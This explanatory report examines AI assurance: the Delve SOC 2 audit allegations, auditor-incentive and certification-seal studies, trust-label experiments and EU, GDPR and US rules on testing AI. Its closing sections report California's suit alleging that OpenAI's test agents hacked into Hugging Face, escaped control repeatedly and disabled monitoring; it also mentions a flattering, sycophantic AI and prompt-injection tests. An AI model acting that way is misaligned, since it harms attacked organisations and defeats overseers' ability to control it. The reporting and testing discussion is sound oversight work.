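Much of the work behind a SOC 2 report is tedious. Staff used to send accountants dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets, but software can now collect the same evidence automatically. Dozens of companies sell this software. Most of these companies are not accounting firms and can't sign the reports, so they refer customers to firms that can.

In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy published a warning from members of the profession about the quality and objectivity of SOC 2 reports. Some tool companies promised results within weeks or even hours, and some advertised networks of accountants producing thousands of reports a year. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, saw signs that speed "may come at the expense of quality and objectivity". Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman described reports so similar that any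 five differed only in the client's logo.

These accountants work for established firms that are losing business to cheaper ones, so they have a reason to complain. The tool companies reply that they make SOC 2 more efficient and open it to smaller businesses, which is probably also true. But the accountants' concern is easy to check. If a firm with ten examiners signs 2,000 reports a year, each examiner has about one day per report, which is too little time to test six months of controls properly, even if software has gathered the evidence.

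The article recommends asking about an accounting firm's size and capacity, its sampling methods, its independence from the tool company and the results of its peer review, in which other accountants inspect its work. It also warns against reports that rely too much on "inquiry", which means taking the client's word. The AICPA is considering a quality badge for firms that issue SOC reports, which buyers would also have to assess.

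### The Delve affair

A month later, one of these tool companies, Delve, was in the news. Two students who had left MIT founded the company in 2023, promising to use AI to get companies through SOC 2 and other audits in days. In July 2025 it raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million. That December, according to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* in the business magazine Inc., a few hundred clients received an anonymous email with a spreadsheet of leaked audit reports. On 18 March 2026 an anonymous author who claimed to work for one of those clients published a long analysis of the leak.

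DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026) accused the company Delve of inventing evidence, writing the auditors' conclusions itself and passing the reports to firms that signed them without checking. The most quoted figure is that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) more carefully says that nearly identical stock language appeared in 493 reports. DeepDelver had searched the files for odd phrases and found a clumsy sentence about scanning devices in all but one of them.

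The sentence came from the part of the report in which a company describes its own security. Delve answered on 20 March that most compliance platforms let clients adopt a fixed set of controls, so reports will naturally overlap. This is a reasonable answer about the 493 reports, because companies that buy the same set of policies will describe themselves in similar words. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve also denied issuing reports, saying that independent, licensed auditors tested the controls and formed the opinions.

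The leak included 259 Type II reports, in which the auditor has to record the result of each test. DeepDelver found the same results in all 259, down to a missing word in one sentence. Shared templates can explain why the reports list the same tests, but not why the results match. For example, every report stated that the auditor could not test how the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left during the period. Even if each company had a 99% chance of keeping all its customers, the chance that all 259 did so would be only about 7%.

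Delve's best defence is that the leaked files were drafts, which the auditors could have changed after testing. DeepDelver compared some drafts with the final reports that clients had published and found no difference except the signature, but the comparison covered only a few companies. An outsider could settle the matter by asking the audit firms for their working papers, the notes and evidence that auditors must keep to support their conclusions.

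Some people suspected that the author worked for a competitor. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, blamed an attacker who he said had bought the product under false pretences and stolen internal data. If so, the attacker may have committed a crime and chosen the most damaging examples. But the theft would not change the wording of the reports, and Kaushik treats the leaked spreadsheet as genuine.

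By then Delve had begun to change its position. On 24 March it offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, TechInformed reported. In a statement, Kaushik apologised for falling short of the company's own standards and announced that Delve was removing some audit firms and halting any automation that interacted with audits. The removals suggest that those firms had not done their work properly, although a company might take all these steps simply to calm its customers.

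According to MIT's student newspaper (The Tech, *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*, 2026), the start-up programme Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, had dropped it from its directory by 9 April. Delve's founders were still denying the allegations and calling them a smear campaign.

Several of Delve's clients made their own checks. Sherry reports that Wispr Flow, which makes dictation software, found gaps "between policy and implementation" and hired one of Delve's rivals. The gaps suggest that Wispr Flow's earlier audit had missed something, but they do not prove fraud, because many companies would find such gaps if they looked. Bland, whose AI agents make phone calls, hired an independent auditor. The coding company Lovable had already left Delve in late 2025.

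Another Delve client, LiteLLM, makes software that connects applications to language models. It was advertising a SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO 27001 certificate (for information security) when it suffered a malware incident in March. A properly audited company can also suffer such an attack, so the incident is weak evidence about Delve. The attack led to a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models, and Mercor's contractors sued. At least one of the first suits named Mercor alone, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. The insurer could find itself in Mercor's position if a supplier with good certificates leaked its customers' data. LiteLLM has since announced a new SOC 2 report and is renewing its certifications with another tool company (LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*).

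Buyers could have noticed some of this earlier. Corporate Compliance Insights describes how purchasing teams demand a SOC 2 report and move on once it arrives. If the insurer's team had compared reports from two Delve clients, it would have seen the same sentences in both within minutes. It could also have looked for details specific to one company, such as the name of the system that holds the customer files.

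### Auditors in Gujarat

Companies seeking a SOC 2 report normally choose and pay their own auditor, as Delve's clients did. Most organisations seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate do the same. The best evidence on the effect of this arrangement comes from an experiment on factory pollution in India.

The state of Gujarat requires plants with a high potential to pollute to hire an environmental auditor every year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different system over two years. They divided 473 plants at random. In one group of 240, the plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

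- The regulator assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors adjusted them to help plants pass.

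On these figures, a clean report was weak evidence that a plant was within the limit. Of every 100 plants, 93 got a clean report. If the seven reported violators were all real, 52 of those 93 were also breaking the limit, or 56%. A clean report would therefore have lowered a regulator's estimate of the chance of a violation only from 59% to 56%.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors. The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest relative to the normal variation between plants. Some managers apparently cut pollution once they could no longer count on a favourable report.

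The experiment is strong evidence that the terms on which auditors work can change what they report. It can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the treated plants received all four together. Assigning auditors at random might achieve little on its own if nobody repeats their measurements.

The size of the effect is harder to estimate for AI. An accountant who lists too many exceptions can lose a client, as the Gujarati auditors could by reporting the truth, but American accountants also risk losing their licences and being sued if they report falsely, so the problem could be smaller. However, an auditor who wanted to please an AI vendor would be harder to catch. An engineer can measure a chimney again and expect a similar reading, but two competent red teams may get very different results from the same claims assistant.

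The central fund is probably the hardest part to copy. Gujarat's regulator could compel every plant to take part, but no single body can compel software companies that sell worldwide. An insurer could come closest by choosing the tester for each product it covers, paying the tester from premiums, and having a second team repeat a fifth of the attacks. Large customers could also insist on appointing the auditor, although each would have to pay for work that its competitors might use for free.

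### Websites with privacy seals

The auditors in Gujarat examined plants that were required to be audited. Voluntary certification has a further problem because the least trustworthy sellers may be the most eager to get a certificate.

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices for a fee and relied heavily on what the sites said about themselves. In *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results*, Edelman (2011) compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor for several hundred thousand popular sites. SiteAdvisor tested each site automatically by downloading its programs and giving it an email address to see how much junk mail followed.

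By these ratings, 5.4% of certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. A cautious visitor should therefore have trusted a site less if it had the seal. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, which rules out the simplest explanation, that ordinary shops are more likely than personal home pages to want seals, and also send more mail.

This was an observational study, so it cannot show that TRUSTe made any site worse. The more likely explanation is that dubious sites had more to gain from a seal and could get one easily, as Spence's signalling theory would predict. Edelman's comparison with BBBOnline, a competing seal run by American consumer-protection bureaus, supports this. BBBOnline had stricter requirements, and the sites it certified were slightly more trustworthy than average. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission found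 that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised.

There are two reasons not to apply the figures directly to AI products. First, nearly 95% of TRUSTe's certified sites were fine, so even this seal was only weak evidence that a site was untrustworthy. Second, SiteAdvisor tested for junk mail and harmful downloads, while TRUSTe certified that a site followed its own privacy policy. A site could follow its policy and still send a lot of junk mail if the policy allowed it. The same mismatch occurs when a buyer takes a SOC 2 report as evidence that an AI assistant will resist prompt injection.

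SOC 2 also differs from the seals because large customers demand it from nearly every supplier. Careful and careless vendors both get a report, so having one is probably weak evidence either way, and the useful information is in the scope, tests and exceptions. ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 are closer to TRUSTe's position, since most vendors can still do without them. Anyone with lists of certified products and reported incidents could repeat Edelman's comparison for AI, though they would have to allow for researchers paying more attention to famous products. If AIUC-1's hostile tests are strict, its result should be closer to BBBOnline's than to TRUSTe's.

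## Surveys and experiments on what makes users and buyers trust AI

According to Edelman's figures, people who trusted a website more because it had a TRUSTe seal were usually wrong to do so. Researchers have since studied how people respond to similar labels on AI. Most measure whether a label raises trust, but few check whether it does so for products that deserve it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

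Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something that could let them down, and trustworthiness is whether that thing deserves the trust. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways trust can fail to match trustworthiness. Undertrust means people avoid a system that would serve them well, and overtrust means they rely on one more than they should. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches trustworthiness.

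Suppose two insurers each use an AI claims assistant that drafts 1,000 replies a week. Claims handlers read half the drafts and catch every mistake in them. At the first insurer, 1% of drafts are wrong, so 5 wrong replies go out each week. At the second, 10% are wrong, so 50 go out. Both assistants then receive the same certificate, and the handlers relax and read only 30% of drafts. The first insurer's handlers read 200 fewer drafts a week and let through 2 more wrong replies, which may be worthwhile. The second insurer's handlers also read 200 fewer but let through 20 more wrong replies, when good assurance would have led them to read more drafts.

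### What the public asks for

The largest survey on the subject is the University of Melbourne's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers questioned 48,340 adults online in 47 countries, with at least 1,001 in each, between November 2024 and January 2025. Most national samples matched the population by age, gender and region. KPMG, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, helped pay for the study, though the university team ran it independently.

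Over half of respondents (54%) were wary of trusting AI. In advanced economies, 39% were willing to trust it, compared with 57% in emerging economies. The researchers also asked people whether they agreed with eight statements that began "I would be more willing to trust an AI system if…".

| Condition | Agreed |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Someone monitors its accuracy and reliability | 84% |
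| Organisations train their staff to use it safely | 84% |
| People can correct, override or challenge its output | 84% |
| Laws, regulations or policies govern its use | 84% |
| It follows international AI standards | 83% |
| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
| An independent third party assures it | 74% |

These percentages include people who only "somewhat" agreed. Respondents did not have to choose between the safeguards or pay for any of them, so their support for all of them is unsurprising. The first seven figures are too close together to rank, but support for independent assurance is clearly lower. KPMG, the survey's sponsor, could sell such assurance, so its commercial interest is unlikely to explain the lower figure.

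Respondents may have wondered who the third party would be, since they could not judge whether to trust an unnamed one. In the online experiment reported in *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals on AI systems generally did not affect trust, but trust increased among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal.

Demand for reassurance seems to be growing. In 17 countries that the Melbourne team had also surveyed in 2022, the share of people who said such safeguards would make them more willing to trust AI rose from 72% to 80%, while trust itself fell in most of those countries. The survey is almost two years old and was done before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so current figures may differ.

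People who thought that existing rules and safeguards were adequate were much more likely to trust AI (the correlation was 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match). But 83% of respondents were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country, and 43% considered the rules adequate, so at least a quarter seem to have considered the rules adequate without being aware of any. The correlation may also partly reflect temperament, since people who are optimistic about AI will probably answer both questions positively.

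### What employees do

The study's employee results cover more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. Of these, 58% deliberately and regularly used AI at work. They were about as wary of it as the general public, yet two in three reported relying on its output without evaluating it, and over half had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Almost half admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies, including by uploading sensitive company information to public tools.

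These figures are the clearest sign in the survey that stated trust is a poor guide to behaviour. A claims handler can tell a researcher that AI makes them nervous and still send AI drafts without reading them. The true figures could well be higher, because people tend to under-report conduct that reflects badly on them, and over half of the employees said they avoided revealing when they had used AI.

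An insurer does not have to rely on what its staff say. It can check the assistant's logs to see how long a handler had each draft open before sending it and how often the handler changed anything. It could also plant a few wrong drafts, addressed to invented customers, and count how many the handlers stop.

### Experiments with certification labels

An experiment can show people a safeguard and measure its effect, whereas surveys rely on people's predictions of how it would affect them. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment with 302 people in Switzerland, a sample that matched the census by age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music, and rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. They then read about the Digital Trust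 Label, a real Swiss label with 35 criteria, and rated the same systems again as if each had received it.

Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems rose by about eight points for the high-stakes uses and five for the low-stakes ones. However, everyone saw the label, so there was no group without it for comparison. People who are asked the same question again just after reading about a label can easily guess what the researchers expect, so some of the increase may have been politeness.

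The researchers also interviewed 12 people, who were more critical. They wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they certify. One asked for a figure showing how often the AI was right, which the label did not provide, and some feared that a label without such figures could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 found that the criterion "fair user interaction" meant what they had expected.

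The newer experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) are better designed because only some participants saw a label. In the largest, 846 people, nearly all in the UK, imagined using a fictional system that sorted job applications or recommended music. On a seven-point scale, trust in the system's competence averaged 5.1 with a label and 4.3 without, and intention to use it averaged 4.0 with a label and 3.4 without. Unlike in the Swiss study, the label made about as much difference when little was at stake as when a lot was.

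The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The same team had run two earlier experiments, with 128 and 232 people recruited mainly through social media. The same simple label on the same fictional hiring system raised this kind of trust by about one point in the first experiment and two points in the second.

The label also lowered trust in products without it. People who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one about 0.3 points less than people who had seen no labels did. That drop would be useful if unlabelled products were worse, but if they only lacked a label because they came from smaller companies that could not yet afford an audit, those companies would unfairly lose customers.

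### An experiment in which certificates made no difference

Tausch and colleagues found no such benefit. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an online bank's adviser invest some of it. One group read about an AI adviser called FinBot but got no information about its quality. Another learned that TÜV, a well-known German inspection organisation, had certified FinBot. A third learned that FinBot had passed formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every possible input. A fourth group had a certified human adviser.

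| | No information | Certified | Formally verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 |

The differences in trust and investment between the three AI groups were small enough to be due to chance. Tausch and colleagues note that the median investment was higher for the verified adviser and suggest that proof might influence behaviour without people noticing. This is possible, but many participants typed round numbers, which can make a median jump from one round figure to the next. The amounts also varied so widely that the true effect of verification on the average investment could plausibly be anything from a decrease of about €3,000 to an increase of about €12,000.

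The proof did make people feel that they understood the adviser better (3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for those who had no information). The researchers see this as a benefit, but they measured only the feeling of understanding, and the short text about verification contained little about how FinBot picked investments.

The British participants responded to a label and the German ones did not, more likely because of the wording they read than because of how much they trusted the systems at the start. The German participants read that certification did not ensure FinBot worked correctly. In the largest British experiment, people without a label read that their system "has not received a certification label", which sounds like a warning. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes a theory that labels work best on systems people already trust moderately, but this does not explain the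 difference, since both groups started just above the middle of their scales. A vendor's certificate will probably have more effect if its competitors have to admit that they lack one, and less if the vendor explains what the certificate leaves out.

### Strong and weak assurance

Buyers need to know how thoroughly a system was checked, but these experiments suggest that most people cannot tell. Formal verification provides far stronger evidence about the property it proves than a certificate does, because testers can try only some of the possible inputs. Yet the German participants trusted the verified and certified advisers almost equally. Wischnewski and colleagues found that people wanted verification the most but understood verification seals the least of all the seals studied.

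Wording alone can affect how people see an AI system. De Almeida and colleagues showed some participants a label that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. This raised trust in the system's competence by a further 0.55 points over the simple version, although nobody had tested the system any more thoroughly. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change how people judged particular driving scenarios, but it did make them see the technology as easier to use and more benevolent.

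For labels to help ordinary users, the organisation that issues them has to separate strong products from weak ones itself, for example by refusing weak products or awarding grades. It can't expect a claims handler to tell from the logo whether the testers spent an afternoon or four months on the product.

### Experience and warnings

At the end of the German experiment, half of the participants learned that their adviser had made 10% a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. If one person were picked at random from each half, the one whose adviser made money would report more trust about 81% of the time. The researchers had told everyone that market conditions were partly responsible, so participants were crediting or blaming the adviser for luck.

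Users can learn about common faults from experience but often miss rare ones, so they most need someone else's tests for faults that are both rare and serious. If the claims assistant leaks another customer's data in 1 of 2,000 queries, a handler who deals with 50 queries a day will wait an average of 40 working days to encounter a leak. By then the handler has probably stopped checking.

A certificate can worsen this by making people less careful at the start. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, describes an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they began, those with a certified system trusted it more (3.53 compared with 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant. Afterwards, their trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been, and a certified system that performed badly violated their expectations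 more than an uncertified one. However, certification helped people using an unreliable system to accept its correct advice.

Warnings seem to reduce trust only slightly. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three warnings on 2,610 people who used an AI system that flattered and agreed with its users. A plain notice that the system was an AI had no detectable effect. Warnings about its flattery lowered trust a little. The largest drop was in trust in its morals, where a person who saw no warning would report more trust than a person who saw one only about 55% of the time. The warnings had little effect on how far people followed the system's advice. A banner telling claims handlers that drafts may contain mistakes is therefore unlikely to be an adequate substitute for a control that stops those mistakes from reaching customers.

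### What business buyers ask vendors

All these experiments used members of the public. A company's purchasing staff have more time and expertise, and can ask the vendor questions. BDO's *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust* lists common concerns among businesses that buy AI: where the models came from, how the vendor validated them and their output, and whether it trained them on customers' data. In security questionnaires, buyers also ask about guardrails, the safeguards that limit what an AI system does. BDO, an accounting firm, sells help with ISO/IEC 42001 and recommends the certificate as a way to answer these questions.

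These are sensible subjects, but a careless vendor could answer many of the usual questions truthfully and still sound reassuring. The insurer would learn more from questions whose answers differ between good and bad products.

| Usual question | Answer almost any vendor could give | More revealing question |
|---|---|---|
| How did you validate the system? | We red-team it before each major release. | How many attacks did you try with the database connected, and how many worked? |
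| What guardrails does it have? | It has filters for prompt injection. | If a hidden instruction gets past the filters, what can the assistant still open or send? |
| Do you train models on our data? | No. | Which companies receive our emails, and how long does each keep them? |

Detailed answers take time to read, and a company with 300 suppliers can't investigate them all. It could reasonably accept a certificate from the maker of an AI tool that translates the canteen menu and save the harder questions for products like the claims assistant.

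Security staff seem uneasy about how quickly some companies are certified. *87% of cybersecurity managers say quick compliance programs are actually increasing risk* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the managers also thought such programmes made businesses less resilient. This agrees with the accountants' warning about fast SOC 2 reports, but a survey of opinion cannot show that quickly certified companies suffer more breaches. The article also notes that fast certification still wins contracts, so buyers may be rewarding something that their own security colleagues distrust.

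None of these studies observed a real purchase. In the Swiss study, 81% of participants said they would prefer an AI system with a label, but nobody asked them to pay more or wait longer for it. Tausch and colleagues suggest that professional buyers, such as those who choose investment software for banks, might respond more strongly to formal verification than the public did.

A vendor could cheaply test whether a certificate or a full summary of its red-team results wins more sales. It could send each document to a random half of its prospective buyers, then compare how many in each group signed and what limits they put on the product. To find out whether buyers' trust is calibrated, researchers would need to give purchasing staff reports on two products, one of which the researchers know is much easier to attack, and see whether the staff give that product less access to customer files.

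## What regulators require and what they accept as evidence

Regulators can often demand evidence from the software company, fine it for withholding evidence and order changes, whereas the insurer's purchasing staff can only ask for evidence. Regulators' rules require companies to test the system, document the process and report failures. These requirements are separate, so a company could test the claims assistant for months by attacking it and still break the rules by keeping no records, or keep perfect records but fail to report a leak.

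Legal texts are good evidence of what companies must do, but not of what they actually do. Many AI rules are also too new for anyone to have enforced them.

### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's most detailed testing and documentation duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Its list includes systems that screen job applicants, judge people's creditworthiness, or assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. An assistant that answers questions about car insurance claims is probably not on the list, but one that helped set health insurance premiums would be.

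Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance, though it chooses the thresholds itself.

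Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and protect the system against outsiders who try to change its behaviour. The article mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. It does not name prompt injection, but hidden text in an email fits the description of such inputs. It sets no maximum attack success rate, so a regulator would have to judge whether, for example, 3 leaks in 200 attempts was acceptable.

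The technical documentation must include test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible, and the provider must keep it for ten years. If the system causes a serious incident, such as serious harm to someone's health or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, the provider must usually tell the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for the most widespread incidents.

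Providers of systems for the high-risk uses on this list carry out the conformity assessment themselves, except for some biometric systems. At the point of sale, the law therefore accepts a company's own account of its own tests, the same kind of evidence the insurer could not use to tell two vendors apart. This account is more credible than a brochure because an authority can demand the file, and a company that misleads the authority can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover.

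### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The EU postponed most of these duties through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to apply, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) give these dates:

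| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on certain uses, and the duty to train staff in using AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, including the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 |
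| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and health insurance pricing |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices |

The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, attributes the postponement partly to delays in writing the technical standards. It describes the core obligations as unchanged, although the amendment softened the training duty. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level.

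According to the law firm Orrick, a high-risk system sold before 2 December 2027 has to meet the new requirements only if the provider substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified. The exemption gives vendors a reason to launch early and then avoid large changes, including ones that would make a product safer. A buyer signing a contract in November 2027 should ask the vendor to meet the requirements anyway.

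Enforcement is not fully in place. By late July 2026, several member states had not appointed all the authorities they need, and the European Commission had not published its final guidance on reporting serious incidents from high-risk systems, a year after it was due.

### Adversarial testing of the largest models

The AI laboratory that licenses its model to the software company may have separate duties. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce any systemic risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since August 2026.

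This is the Act's clearest requirement for red-teaming, but it has little direct benefit for the insurer. The tests cover large-scale harms, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, but not the assistant's connection to a customer database. The laboratory must describe the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it, but need not give them its red-team findings. The software company could ask for those findings in its contract.

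The amendment also changed who supervises some finished products. The AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising most systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both. Two similar claims assistants offered to the insurer could therefore have different regulators. The AI Office would supervise the laboratory's own product, while a national authority would usually still supervise a rival product built on a licensed model.

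### The data protection impact assessment

The claims assistant handles personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to it whatever its risk class under the AI Act. An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. A new system that searches policyholders' files and medical reports would probably need one. The insurer is responsible for the assessment because it decides why and how to use the data, but the software company must help.

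Article 35 of the GDPR sets out what the assessment must contain:

- a description of the processing and its purpose
- a judgement on whether the processing is necessary and proportionate
- the risks to the people whose data it uses
- the measures that will reduce those risks

Without tests, the insurer has to guess at the risks. Privacy red-teaming can provide evidence of how a harm could happen and whether a safeguard stops it. Suppose the assistant reveals a separated policyholder's new address to their former partner in 12 of 40 attempts. The privacy team records the harm as severe and likely. Engineers then stop the assistant from opening the address field, and 300 new attempts all fail. The insurer can now describe the remaining risk in its assessment with some confidence, provided it also states which kinds of request the testers tried.

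The assessment also helps the red team because it lists every place the data goes. The team may learn, for example, that the assistant copies messages to a log that nobody has tested.

If the risk is still high after these measures, the insurer must consult the data protection authority before going ahead. The authority normally has eight weeks to give its advice, and can take six more for a complex case. Otherwise, the assessment may stay in the insurer's files until the authority asks for it, since the GDPR does not require organisations to publish it.

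The GDPR also contains the other two demands. Article 32 requires organisations to have a process for regularly testing their security measures where the risk warrants it. If personal data leaks, the insurer must report the breach to the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high, and keep a record of every breach, including those it did not have to report. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting reporting to high-risk breaches.

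To meet the deadline, the insurer may need a log of the files the assistant opened, because staff can use the log to work out within hours whose data left the company.

### Voluntary guidance and deceptive claims in the United States

In the United States, the main federal guidance on AI risk is voluntary. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the system's setting and possible harms, "measure" covers the tests, and "manage" covers the decisions that follow. For the claims assistant, examples of the four, in order, might be the rule on who can accept a Critical finding, the threat model, the 200 test emails and the restriction on the mail server. A companion document for generative AI, published in 2024, recommends red-teaming.

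NIST does not check whether anyone follows its AI Risk Management Framework, so a vendor can easily claim to be "aligned with NIST". The framework is still useful to a buyer who asks to see the work a vendor has done under each function.

A false claim about testing can be illegal even when the testing is voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, has applied that ban to several AI companies. In 2025, it alleged that Workado had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when an independent test found it was 53% accurate on general text. In 2024, it alleged that the facial-recognition company IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for its claims that its software had no racial or gender bias and could not be fooled by a photo or video. Both companies agreed to orders requiring them to have reliable evidence for such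 claims in future.

A vendor that advertises its claims assistant as "resistant to prompt injection" should therefore keep the test report that supports the phrase, along with the version tested and the date. In Spence's terms, the ban on deceptive claims makes a false signal more expensive. But it does not require vendors to send a signal, and if a vendor publishes nothing about its tests, the FTC has no claim about them to examine.

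State laws add duties for particular companies. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. More than 20 states have adopted a bulletin from the association of state insurance regulators, under which insurers should have a written programme for managing AI, including AI they buy. An American insurer could expect its regulator to ask how it had checked the claims assistant, and a vendor's certificate alone would be weak evidence.

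### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack in which its test agents broke into Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

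The state argues in its complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were skilled at hacking and sometimes deceptive, removed their safeguards for testing, put them in an environment with exploitable flaws, and missed or ignored signs that the models had escaped. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading customers and the public by promising strict controls that it did not apply. The deception claim resembles the FTC's cases, while the nuisance claim would make unsafe testing itself unlawful, whatever the company had promised.

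OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single out one company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and its framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals, and said it would keep working with the attorney general. The first argument could also hurt OpenAI, because if every laboratory knew models might misbehave this way, the company would find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected the attack.

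In 2017 a California appeal court upheld nuisance liability against former makers of lead paint because they had promoted it for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. But their paint remained in many thousands of houses, whereas the OpenAI agents attacked a small number of organisations from a laboratory. The state will have to persuade the court that the danger extends to the public as a whole.

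No court has yet tested the allegations, and the two sides disagree about basic facts. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. But according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal alert led its staff to the attack, and they then told Hugging Face. The attorney general also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages, while OpenAI describes its dealings with the office as constructive.

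The state's case relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. According to the complaint, the company admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had published 19 cases by mid-October, though the two counts may use different definitions. Boone reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had disabled monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other companies' lawyers may well conclude that publishing less is safer.

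### Financial supervisors in the United States and Singapore

Financial supervisors have long asked banks to check their statistical models, but they disagree about how far to extend this to generative AI.

Three American bank regulators, including the OCC, replaced their 15-year-old guidance on model risk in April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes principles for developing, validating and monitoring models, including those from vendors. It excludes generative AI and agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is not enforceable, so regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

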